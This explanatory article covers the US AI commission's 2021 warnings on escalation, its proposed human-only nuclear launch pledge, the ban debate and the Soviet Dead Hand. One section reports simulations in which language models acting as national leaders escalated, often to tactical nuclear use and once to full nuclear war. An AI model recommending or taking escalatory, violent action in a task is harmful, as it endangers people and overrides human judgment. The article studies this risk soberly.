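# The US National Security Commission on AI on escalation and nuclear command and control

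## The commission and how a nuclear launch is ordered

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary advisory body that Congress created in 2018 to study what artificial intelligence (AI) would mean for US security. It worked from 2019 to 2021. Much of its final report, published in March 2021, concerns the technology race with China, including talent, microchips, research funding and faster adoption of AI by the armed forces. In Chapter 4, on autonomous weapons and the risk of escalation, the commission warned that AI-enabled weapons could widen a conflict against every government's intentions. It asked the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

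### Mandate, members and dates

Elise Stefanik, a Republican representative from New York, introduced a bill for such a commission on 20 March 2018, a date she recalled at a hearing in September 2020 (House Armed Services Committee, *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The text before the U.S. Congress provided for 11 members and already listed "escalation dynamics" among the subjects they were to study. President Trump signed the measure into law on 13 August 2018 as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the yearly statute that sets US defense policy. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) described Stefanik as the key lawmaker behind the provision.

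Section 1051 of the act, titled *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, established an independent commission in the executive branch. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, quoted the part of the commission's charge that matters most for Chapter 4. The commissioners were to examine the risks of American and foreign advances in military AI, including those related to the law of armed conflict and "escalation dynamics". Congress had therefore assigned the subject of escalation before the commission had any members.

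Congress and the executive branch nominated fifteen commissioners, according to the preface of NSCAI's *Final Report*. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Most of the others listed in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* came from technology companies or research, including Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Mignon Clyburn had spent nine years on the Federal Communications Commission.

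The commission began work in the spring of 2019. It published an initial report that July and interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020. It did not hold a public meeting until 20 July 2020, after a federal court ruled that it must open its sessions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). It released a draft of the final report in January 2021 and met to review it on 25 January, as announced in the Federal Register (2021). On 1 March 2021 the commissioners unanimously approved the final text and sent it to Congress and the president, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). They also had until 28 February to review a draft classified annex in a closed process, according to another notice in the Federal Register (2021), so the published chapter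 may not include everything they told the government.

The commission dissolved on 1 October 2021. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported the commission's claim that more than 19 of its recommendations had entered the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. The NDIA (2021), a defense industry association, praised its influence on several other bills. These accounts are poor evidence of how Chapter 4 fared, because the 2021 act was already law when the commission released its draft, and most of the eleven provisions the House had first taken up came from proposals on the AI workforce.

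### How Chapter 4 took shape

In May 2020 the commission published a notice in the Federal Register (2020) asking for public comments by 30 September. Three research and advocacy groups, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, jointly submitted *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) on the last day. They warned of "flash wars", conflicts that automated systems on both sides could start faster than officials could stop them. They wanted human oversight of any AI system with partial or full control over highly destructive weapons, "nuclear in particular". They also asked for more emergency lines between senior officials in rival countries and regular dialogues on AI safety with competitors as well as allies.

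The three groups also asked for a new executive order on autonomous weapons that would cover nuclear destabilization and escalation, among other risks. Chapter 4 did not recommend one. The commission judged instead that the Defense Department's existing procedures could ensure the weapons were used safely and lawfully.

The Arms Control Association, a Washington membership group, then arranged an informal meeting between arms control experts and representatives of the commission on 24 November 2020. The association itself published the public account of the meeting, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021). The experts argued that commanders who relied too heavily on AI-enabled command systems in the heat of battle could escalate rashly, perhaps as far as early and unintended nuclear use. The danger would grow, they argued, if both sides relied on them this way and the fighting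 moved faster than humans could understand. They proposed that humans keep control of every decision involving nuclear weapons, that designers build "tripwires" into advanced command systems to block escalatory moves no human had approved, and that the United States raise these dangers in its strategic talks with Russia and open similar talks with China.

According to Klare, all of this entered the commission's report "in one form or another". The overlap is most telling in the case of "tripwires", an unusual word that appeared less than two months later in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021). Human control of nuclear weapons is a much more common idea, and the commission had already received it in the September comment, which cited an earlier article by Klare. Klare also organized the meeting, so he has an interest in its having mattered. The commission wrote only that it had consulted civil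 society, academic organizations and government agencies, and none of the chapter's 32 endnotes mentions the meeting.

The main ideas hardly changed between January and March. The passage on the nuclear pledge is the same almost word for word in the draft and in the final chapter, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, and so is the passage on tripwires. The edits elsewhere are small, though a few have some substance:

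- The draft announced "four recommendations" and then listed five. The final text has the right number, and a new table that pairs each risk with an action.
- The call for an "equivalent dialogue" with China became one for an "equivalent meaningful dialogue", and the commission added that military, diplomatic and security officials from both sides should take part.
- A global treaty banning autonomous weapons, which in the draft was "not in the interest" of US or international security, was in March "not currently" in that interest.
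- The draft credited China with having already developed autonomous weapon systems. In the final text China is pursuing more autonomous functions and exporting armed drones that have some.

The nuclear parts of the chapter changed little during the weeks of public review, so if outsiders shaped them, they did so before the draft came out.

The commission also explained, in a note at the end of the final chapter, why the chapter has no "Blueprint for Action". Blueprints elsewhere in the report set out concrete steps for departments, sometimes with draft legislation and executive orders. For Chapter 4 the commission chose, "given the importance of the topic", to put its arguments and the specific actions in the chapter itself. Anyone in Congress who wanted to enact the pledge therefore had a paragraph of argument to work from but no bill text.

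The five recommendations are:

1. Affirm publicly that only human beings can authorize the employment of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.
2. Discuss AI's effect on crisis stability in the existing US-Russia Strategic Security Dialogue, and create an equivalent dialogue with China.
3. Work with allies on international standards of practice for developing, testing and using AI-enabled and autonomous weapons.
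4. Pursue technical means of verifying compliance with future arms control agreements on such weapons.
5. Fund research on technical means of preventing their proliferation.

The tripwires appear under the second recommendation rather than as a numbered recommendation of their own. The commission lists them, next to a proposed agreement on incidents between autonomous military systems, as something the three powers might one day agree on.

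### From warning to launch

The commission presented its nuclear pledge as an affirmation of existing policy. It quoted the Pentagon's 2020 *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, under which a decision to use nuclear weapons "requires the explicit authorization of the President of the United States". That authorization is one step in a longer process. The people, sensors, communications and procedures that detect a nuclear attack and carry a nuclear order make up nuclear command and control, usually shortened to NC3. The detailed procedures are secret, but the outline is public.

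The chain starts with satellites, whose infrared detectors pick up the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. Later in the flight, ground radars track the missile or its warheads. Warning crews look for agreement between the two kinds of sensor because they work on different physical principles, so a fault that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to do so in the other.

Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado then use the data to judge, within minutes, whether North America is under attack and how confident they are. A satellite launch, a missile test or a software fault can look alarming at first.

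If the warning appears credible, the Pentagon's command center connects the president to a conference with the secretary of defense and senior commanders, including the head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. A military aide who travels with the president carries a briefcase with the prepared attack options. The advisers can brief the president and raise objections, but the president doesn't need anyone's consent to order a launch.

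A president who decides to launch must prove his identity to the command center with a code from a card that he keeps with him. This authenticates the order as the president's but does not test whether it is wise. The command center then sends a short coded message to the forces. Crews in underground launch centers and on submarines check the message against codes in their safes, and at least two people must act together to launch. Unlike bombers, missiles cannot be recalled once launched.

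The time a president has to decide depends on where the attack comes from. By rounded, unclassified estimates, a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps 15 minutes or less. The president has only part of that time, because detection and assessment take up the first minutes, and crews need several more at the end to receive the order and launch their missiles before the warheads arrive. Analysts commonly estimate that a land-based attack leaves ten minutes or less for the decision. A submarine attack may leave almost no time.

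These figures apply when a president wants to fire the land-based missiles before an incoming strike destroys them. US submarines at sea would probably survive such a strike, so the president could also wait. If the United States used nuclear weapons first, incoming missiles would not limit the time to decide.

### Terms and grades of follow-up

*Inadvertent escalation* occurs when a conflict widens or becomes more violent without any government deciding that it should. Suppose a navy hunting enemy submarines in a conventional war sinks one that carries nuclear missiles. The enemy has lost part of its nuclear forces and must guess why, even though the navy's government never ordered an attack on them. NSCAI said AI could cause this kind of escalation through machine failure, untested interactions between opposing systems, and misread signals.

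*Crisis stability* is a condition in which neither side in a crisis sees an advantage in striking first. Weapons that are likely to survive an attack support it, because their owner can wait without losing the ability to retaliate. Short warning times and vulnerable missiles weaken it.

A process has a *human in the loop* if it cannot proceed unless a person acts. The launch sequence requires human action at several points, including the president's decision and the crews' joint action. People often use the phrase more loosely. Schmidt told the House Armed Services Committee in September 2020 that the US military "has a rule of human in the loop", which overstates the policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the commission held that once a person has authorized an attack on a target or group of targets,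 a machine may complete the remaining steps. It considered requiring a person's approval at every step "neither realistic nor desirable". Its position on nuclear weapons is stricter, but only at one step, where it requires a human to authorize their use.

What governments did about the five recommendations falls into three grades, according to the evidence for a link with the commission.

A follow-up is *traceable* if the later document credits the commission, even just in a citation, or if one of its drafters does so publicly. Stefanik did this at the same hearing, when she told the commissioners that eleven amendments she had sponsored came from their recommendations.

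It is *parallel* if a government adopted the same measure and gave no such credit. Close timing and similar wording are not enough for the higher grade, because officials, scholars and advocates were sharing the same ideas before the commission wrote them down. By this standard, Chapter 4's own link to the November 2020 meeting is parallel. Although the tripwires match and the dates fit, the only person to assert that the meeting influenced the chapter wrote for the organizer.

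*None found* means that no known public document shows a government acting on the recommendation. A government may still have acted. The label is weakest as evidence of inaction on the research proposals for verification and proliferation, because a classified program in either field could run for years without leaving a public trace.

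## How the report says AI could escalate a war

NSCAI's warning about escalation takes up one paragraph of Chapter 4. Besides machine failure, untested interactions and misread signals, the commission warned that AI will probably speed up and automate warfare "across the board", leaving less time and room to de-escalate. It gave no example of any of these four causes, and none of the chapter's endnotes supports the paragraph. Analysts had already worked out concrete cases for some of the causes, but the others have to be illustrated with hypothetical ones.

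### Four causes of unintended escalation

Suppose a warship has its missile defenses in automatic mode during a standoff. The software mistakes an enemy patrol plane for an incoming missile, and the ship shoots it down with its crew aboard. The enemy government knows only that the ship fired, so it orders a strike on the ship's home port. The software made the first error, but people chose the automatic setting and ordered the strike. Missile defenses can already run almost fully autonomously, according to a December 2020 analysis by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, which also noted that misidentification could bring down a civilian aircraft.

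It is much harder to foresee how two opposing systems will interact than to find faults in one. For example, one navy might program its drone boats to stay close to any vessel they are shadowing, while another programs its boats to treat a fast approach from behind as an attack. When the second navy's boats turn away to shake off their followers, the followers speed up to keep contact. The second navy's boats classify this as an attack and open fire. All the boats have behaved as designed, and neither navy could have found the problem in testing because neither has the other's code. The "flash wars" that advocacy groups described to the commission in 2020 are this kind of interaction happening as fast as the machines can act.

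Laird (2020), a researcher at the think tank RAND, acknowledged in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* that signals are hard to interpret even when humans make all the decisions. He described how autonomous weapons could make this problem worse. One side in a war might reduce its attacks to show restraint or make room for negotiation. The other side's weapons, programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity, would respond to the lull by attacking harder. The first government would then conclude that its enemy had rejected the offer, although nobody on the other side may have noticed it.

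The fourth cause is speed. Suppose drones from two armies start fighting over a disputed border at two in the morning, and within twenty minutes they are attacking radars and fuel depots well behind it. When ministers meet an hour later, it is too late to decide whether to fight. The danger arises because governments deliberate more slowly than the machines fight. Speed can also do harm before the first shot. Laird argued that a state facing weapons that decide at machine speed will fear a sudden, crippling blow and feel pressure to strike first. This loss of crisis stability can occur without any malfunction, as long as officials believe the other side's weapons are fast.

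Malfunctions and untested interactions are mainly technical problems that engineers can study. Misread signals and lost time depend as much on how frightened officials act on limited information. Speed also makes the other causes worse, because it removes the time in which someone might have discovered that the patrol plane was a mistake.

### The four judgments and the argument over a ban

Before this warning the commission set out four judgments that are much more favorable to the weapons.

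The commission held that AI-enabled and autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, if a human commander or operator authorizes their use and the weapons are properly designed and tested. Better target recognition could also spare civilians. The commission cited a study that traced about half of the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentified targets. The commander would still have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage and would remain responsible for the decision.

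The commission also judged that existing Pentagon procedures are good enough. It pointed to legal reviews of new weapons, to the lawyers who advise commanders in the field, and to the department's directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires senior approval before development and again before fielding. It found "little evidence" that US competitors have equally rigorous procedures. Russia and China had published nothing comparable to the directive, and Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria. The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

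The judgment about lawful use depends on the weapon being "properly designed and tested", and such a weapon is by definition unlikely to fail in the ways that the escalation paragraph describes. Lawful use can also be destabilizing, because a legal attack on a military radar can still convince the enemy that a nuclear strike is next.

Against a ban the commission gave three grounds:

- States had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. A treaty might be unclear, or might restrict weapons the United States already has.
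- Nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside the weapons, and states would refuse because that would expose their systems.
- Russian and Chinese promises would probably be "empty ones", so a treaty would mostly constrain countries that obey the law. It could also divide the United States from any ally that joined, and make it harder for their forces to fight together.

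Defining autonomous weapons seems to be less of a problem than the commission suggested. A March 2021 critique of the report in Just Security, a US site on law and security, pointed out that the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both generally understand them as weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention. That definition is clear enough to begin negotiations, but it is also very broad, since it seems to cover a warship's missile defenses in automatic mode. The commission's concern about existing US weapons was therefore better founded than its concern about clarity.

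Verification is the strongest of the three grounds. A software change can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one, and an inspector looking at it from outside would see no difference. But the commission did not apply this standard consistently. In the same chapter, it admitted that nobody could verify a commitment on nuclear launch from Russia and China, but asked for one anyway because it "could still be stabilizing". The commission could answer that the nuclear promise only restates existing US policy, while a ban would take away weapons the armed forces want. That is a reasonable answer, but it has more to do with US interests than with verification.

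On the third ground, the critics and the commission were partly addressing different proposals. East Asia Forum's *Human decisions still needed in artificial intelligence for war* (2021) urged President Biden to disregard the commission's advice and look for an innovative way to keep human judgment in war. The ICRC's proposals, as Just Security summarized them, stop well short of a total ban. They would limit the types of autonomous weapon and the situations in which armies use them, and would require people to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off. Just Security argued that agreed limits would build confidence in a shared reading of the law and reduce the risk of escalation. The commission argued against a complete prohibition, and its case is weaker against limits like these. It left open the possibility of future rules on specific types of weapon, provided that states could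 verify them.

### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

The best-known test of the warnings with human players came before the final report. For RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues ran a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all fielded large numbers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The players acted as the governments and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. Some used that choice to signal resolve.

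The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's analysis recounted the game move by move. China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defenses set to full autonomy. China only watched the exercise, but next, at its AI's direction, it sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move baffled the American side and failed.

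China then took a harder line and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt its submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The first deaths came when the allies sank a Chinese submarine with its crew. China responded by firing missiles at the allied fleets around the islands. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers had the game gone on.

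RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation in the game. Speed plays little part in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, where the turning points are a machine-directed blockade that people could not interpret and players' readiness to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft. The commission lists misread signals as a cause of escalation, which fits the blockade well. Its list omits the other pattern, in which removing crews makes the early steps of a conflict easier to take, until one side hits a crewed target.

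RAND also considered how escalation depends on who makes the decisions and who is present in battle. It judged escalation least likely when humans decide and machines do most of the fighting, which roughly describes the allies in the game, and most likely when machines decide and humans are exposed, which was closer to China's position. The allies' caution put them at a disadvantage, since China could choose when to escalate and they mostly reacted.

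All of this is based on a wargame in which the US and Chinese sides differed in much more than their use of AI. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended further wargames. The game covered conventional war, so it provides no direct evidence about nuclear use. It shows that people can plausibly reach these outcomes, but not how often they would.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to simulate a crisis many times at little cost. The commission finished its work before these models were in common use, and its paragraph on escalation is about weapons. Experiments with language models are therefore mostly relevant to decision support, and only loosely relevant to drones or missile defenses.

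In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations, all controlled by the same model in each run. They compared five models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a base version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Each run lasted 14 turns, and each turn represented a day. On each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. A separate model then summarized the consequences for everyone. Runs began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. The researchers scored each run by the severity of the nations' actions.

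All five models showed some escalation, and most escalated even in the runs that began peacefully. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a nation launched nuclear weapons. In their written justifications, the models sometimes cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first. Rivera and colleagues cautioned that the wording of their prompts probably affected the behavior, and that their results are not strong evidence of how such agents would act in general. The models are also long out of date, and the study is useful today mainly as an early demonstration that harmless-looking starting conditions can still lead to escalation.

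In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had AI models simulate the players of a two-move wargame that human experts had also played. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The results also depended on the model and its instructions, so findings about "AI" from such a game often apply only to the model and prompt tested.

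The newest of these experiments, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), uses much stronger models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, through 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, issued a public signal, and chose a private action that did not have to match it. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

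At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from a rule that Payne had built in to represent miscommunication, unauthorized action or technical failure, which gave a nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. In both games GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme action, and the rule escalated it to full nuclear war. (Some of the paper's footnotes still describe both wars as the model's own choice, which the main text corrects.) Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. This resembles the commission's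 first cause followed by its third, a malfunction that the enemy mistakes for a decision. Because Payne built the malfunctions into the games, the results show what might follow from a malfunction but not how likely one is.

Deadlines made a large difference. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained and lost every game it played against the other two models. When the scenario set a final turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 percent of them. This is weak evidence for the commission's point about pace, because a deadline in the game did not shorten the time available for thinking. The models went through the same steps on every turn, but waiting now meant certain defeat. That resembles the position of a leader who believes the chance to act is running out more than that of one who has ten minutes to respond to a missile warning. Payne also acknowledged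 that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they came with.

The scoring matters even more. On each turn, territory shifted toward the side that had taken the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap, and a player that gained enough territory won outright. Both sides lost forces in nuclear combat, but a model playing to win still had good reason to out-escalate its opponent. This makes the 95 percent figure a poor guide to how the same models would behave under other rules. The scoring doesn't explain everything, since GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in only 17 percent of its games without a deadline under the same scoring. Payne warned that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of the findings.

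### What a simulated leader can show

In these simulations, one model made all of a government's decisions. In reality, anyone in the chain from warning to launch may hesitate or ask whether the radar is faulty. The simulated leaders had no crews who could refuse orders, and no voters or families. "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions," Payne wrote. He expected AI to be used instead in target selection, assessments of escalation and crisis communication.

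The experiments are more informative about software that advises. Rivera and colleagues pointed out that officials under pressure may follow a model's suggestions with little thought, in which case the suggestions would in practice become the decisions. If so, it matters that one model recommends restraint until a deadline approaches and then recommends a nuclear strike, because an official who had tested it only in calm scenarios would not know this. But none of the experiments put such a model next to a human adviser in a working command post, so it remains an assumption that bad advice would lead to a bad decision.

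According to an article in War on the Rocks, a US defense publication, researchers need to calibrate AI players and run games in large numbers, like scientific experiments, to get "beyond anecdote". By that standard, RAND's game and Payne's tournament are both early work. In both, opponents misread each other and escalation surprised their designers, but researchers can't use either to estimate the probability of war.

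### Objections to the commission's account

Elsewhere in the final report, the commission urged the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025. Klare had noticed the tension between the report's call for speed and its warning about speed while the text was still a draft. The commission came close to stating this problem when it wrote that competition could push states to field untested systems and could favor designs that react faster and leave less time for human oversight. It offered this as a reason to distrust rivals, but the same pressure acts on the United States. The Future of Life Institute (2020) and its two partner groups had asked the commission to balance the pursuit of military advantage against the risks of arms races and unintentional escalation.

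In the commission's defense, a military can prepare for AI without handing decisions to it. Rivals will probably field these systems anyway, and a military that understands them is better able to test and restrain them. The commission devoted part of another chapter to testing. This defense holds up well for malfunctions, less well for interactions with an enemy's secret software, and hardly at all for speed, since a thoroughly tested weapon is just as fast. RAND's game suggests that commanders will also resist slowing down, because the side that kept humans in charge lost the initiative. The commission's remedies for speed, mainly talks and built-in stops it called tripwires, depend largely on Russia and China agreeing to them. The United States can prepare for AI without their agreement, so it will probably do that first.

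A second objection is that the commission said the United States "cannot assume" that other countries will test their systems properly, but expressed no similar doubt about American ones. Laird described how US and allied weapons could cause escalation while working exactly as planned. Better testing by Russia or the United States would not prevent this. In his example, set around 2030, NATO is trying to expel a Russian invasion force and uses swarms of autonomous weapons against air defenses and command posts in Kaliningrad, Russian territory on the Baltic. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks. Russia could mistake the attack for the start of an attempt to disarm it, and might use nuclear weapons while it still could.

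The commission had some basis for the distinction, because the United States had published its rules and its rivals had not. But secrecy is weak evidence that rules don't exist, and published rules matter only if a government is committed to following them. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) disputed the Pentagon's commitment after the department, on 27 February 2026, rejected limits set by the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let it use the company's products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. The advocacy group called the rejection a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The episode doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a quarrel over a supplier's terms does not show that the department's weapon reviews have failed. But the commission's confidence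 rested heavily on the department's "commitment" to its procedures, which can change with the leadership.

Just Security's main complaint was about civilians. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose a specific target, so he doesn't know exactly where or when it will strike, or whom it will kill. A weapon that learns what to target is harder to predict, perhaps even for its developers. According to the critique, the commission treated malfunctions, unknown interactions and speed as causes of escalation, but said much less about how the same unpredictability affects people living in a war zone.

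Besides its argument about mistaken identification, the commission wrote that a weapon operating for long periods in a changing environment, such as a city, may need more frequent human authorization than one under water or in space. It left each system's designers and commanders to decide how often, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted fixed limits.

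## The case for a public pledge on nuclear launch

In its first recommendation, NSCAI asked the United States to declare that decisions to authorize nuclear use "must only be made by humans, not by an AI-enabled or autonomous system". It wanted the Pentagon to repeat this in its next Nuclear Posture Review, which usually sets out a new administration's nuclear policy. The government would then press Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states to make similar statements. If neither Russia nor China was willing, the commission wanted "a strong international pressure campaign" to condemn them. It did not say what to do if one agreed and the other refused. The United States adopted a version of the pledge in 2022, and China agreed to a simpler one in 2024.

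### What the pledge covers

The pledge covers only the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and the commission expected AI to help with other parts of nuclear command and control, such as detecting a launch. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control with Russia, complained in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people misread the recommendation as a ban on AI throughout the system. He called that reading "profoundly wrong".

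The word "authorize" leaves open how close to the launch the human decision must come. In a crisis, a president could approve a set of responses in advance and switch on a system that launches one of them when its sensors report an attack. A lawyer could then argue that a human had authorized the launch hours earlier. The commission accepted this reasoning for conventional weapons, where a machine may complete an attack once a person has approved the target. It can hardly have meant to accept it for nuclear weapons, because the aim it listed with this recommendation was to prevent unintended nuclear war "due to AI-enabled launch authorization". The timing matters because the best-known Soviet design for automatic retaliation and the best-known American proposal both begin with a leader's approval.

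The commission gave several reasons for stating publicly what was already US policy. A pledge would show that the United States used AI responsibly in its armed forces. It would make rivals less afraid of an AI-enabled "bolt-from-the-blue" strike, a surprise attack without a preceding crisis, and might encourage them to make the same promise. Countries that trusted each other not to build risky launch systems would also have less incentive to build their own.

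The argument that a pledge would ease fears of a surprise attack is weaker than it looks. In the last years of the Soviet Union and just after its collapse, researchers for BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed former Soviet defense officials. Nearly all of them had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). They feared a deliberate attack by American leaders, and a promise that only humans can order an attack would not ease that fear. The pledge could reassure a government with the narrower fear of faulty American software.

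### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

The commission argued that even unverifiable pledges could help because they address "a classic prisoner's dilemma". In that game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The commission's reasoning fits a different game, usually called an assurance game or stag hunt.

The difference shows up if two nuclear-armed states each choose whether to automate their launch decisions or refrain. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one state, and the game is the same for the other.

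| | Both refrain | Only this state automates | Only the rival automates | Both automate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival refrains gets 4 points by automating and 3 by refraining. If the rival automates, the state gets 2 by automating and 1 by refraining. Automating is better by one point either way, so a state will automate even if it has been reassured and is certain that its rival will refrain.

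The assurance game starts from the idea that an automated launch system is dangerous to its owner, because a false alarm could start a war. A state would rather not have one, but it would also hate to be the only one without. If *p* is the probability that the rival refrains, the expected payoffs are:

- refrain: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
- automate: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Refraining is better when 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* is above one half. In this case, confidence in the rival does reduce the incentive to automate, as the commission claimed.

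The threshold depends on how badly a state would fare if it were the only one without automation. If that outcome is worth 0 instead of 1, refraining is the better choice only when the rival is more than two-thirds likely to refrain. A government that expects to lose its leaders and most of its missiles in a first strike therefore needs more reassurance than one with submarines safely at sea.

A state could also want an automated system regardless of what its rival does. Its leaders might trust machines more than people to carry out launch orders, or they might want to guarantee retaliation after their own deaths. The Soviet Union seems to have had both motives. The commission acknowledged the first motive in an endnote and wrote that a political agreement was unlikely to change such leaders' minds. It thought the offer was worth making anyway, because a refusal would draw attention to the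 other country's behavior.

### The Soviet Dead Hand

Soviet planners in the 1970s feared that an American strike would kill the leadership and cut communications before anyone could order a response. They designed a backup system called Perimeter, better known in English as the Dead Hand. Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist at the Brookings Institution, described it for American readers in a New York Times article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). By his account it worked in five steps:

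1. In a crisis, the general staff sends an activation message to a radio station in a bunker near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Instruments check whether the station has lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both have happened, the station forms a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to special communications rockets as far as 600 miles away.
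4. The rockets launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order.
5. Nuclear missiles receive the order and launch without any action by their local crews.

US intelligence watched a rehearsal on 13 November 1984 but at first saw nothing unusual in it. A communications rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed the launch order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

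Accounts largely agree on the communications rockets but differ on the third step. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, David Hoffman, who wrote the arms race history *The Dead Hand*, described the bunker officers as a "human firewall". "It wasn't fully automatic," he said, although people still argued over whether the officers would have deliberated or simply followed their drill. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) likewise describes a semiautonomous system that passed launch authority to an official in the bunker.

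The men who knew the Soviet program best disagreed about whether the military had deployed an automatic trigger for nuclear launch. General Andrian Danilevich told the BDM researchers that the Soviets had explored one but stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the military had deployed one, to be switched on only in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said in September 1993 that he and his staff had designed the trigger, with sensors for ground shock, light and radiation. Two of his superiors approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on another general's advice, and it "was never realized", according to the interview record in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

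Surikov had no obvious reason to deny that his own invention had entered service, and his story fits Danilevich's and Hoffman's. It seems more likely that people kept control of the last step, though the evidence is thin. The interviewer wrote up Surikov's answers from notes, years after the events. The published accounts also share a source, Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system. He gave Blair key details, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), and he is one of two men quoted in a Wired article excerpted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. Blair also had other sources, including US officials.

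The commission cited public reports that Russia had installed a dead hand "to automate nuclear launch authorization". If officers in the bunker made the final decision, that description is wrong, and Russia could truthfully make the human-authority pledge without changing Perimeter. The United States once addressed the same danger by giving military commanders advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair dated these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s. They would also satisfy a pledge that requires only a human decision, although they are hard to reconcile with the rule that the president must explicitly authorize nuclear use.

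Perimeter may even have made a crisis somewhat safer. Yarynich and another Soviet insider told Wired that it was meant to restrain impatient leaders, who could wait out a doubtful warning because retaliation was assured. Hoffman similarly thought the purpose was to relieve pressure on aging leaders. If they were right, Perimeter addressed the shortage of time that worried the commission, but it also created a new way for war to start by mistake.

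The other motive was distrust of officers. Some Soviet commanders worried that the human operators might have pangs of conscience and wanted a computer to do the job instead, according to a review of Hoffman's book in Kirkus Reviews. An American pledge would not have reassured these commanders, because they doubted their own men.

### The proposal for an American version

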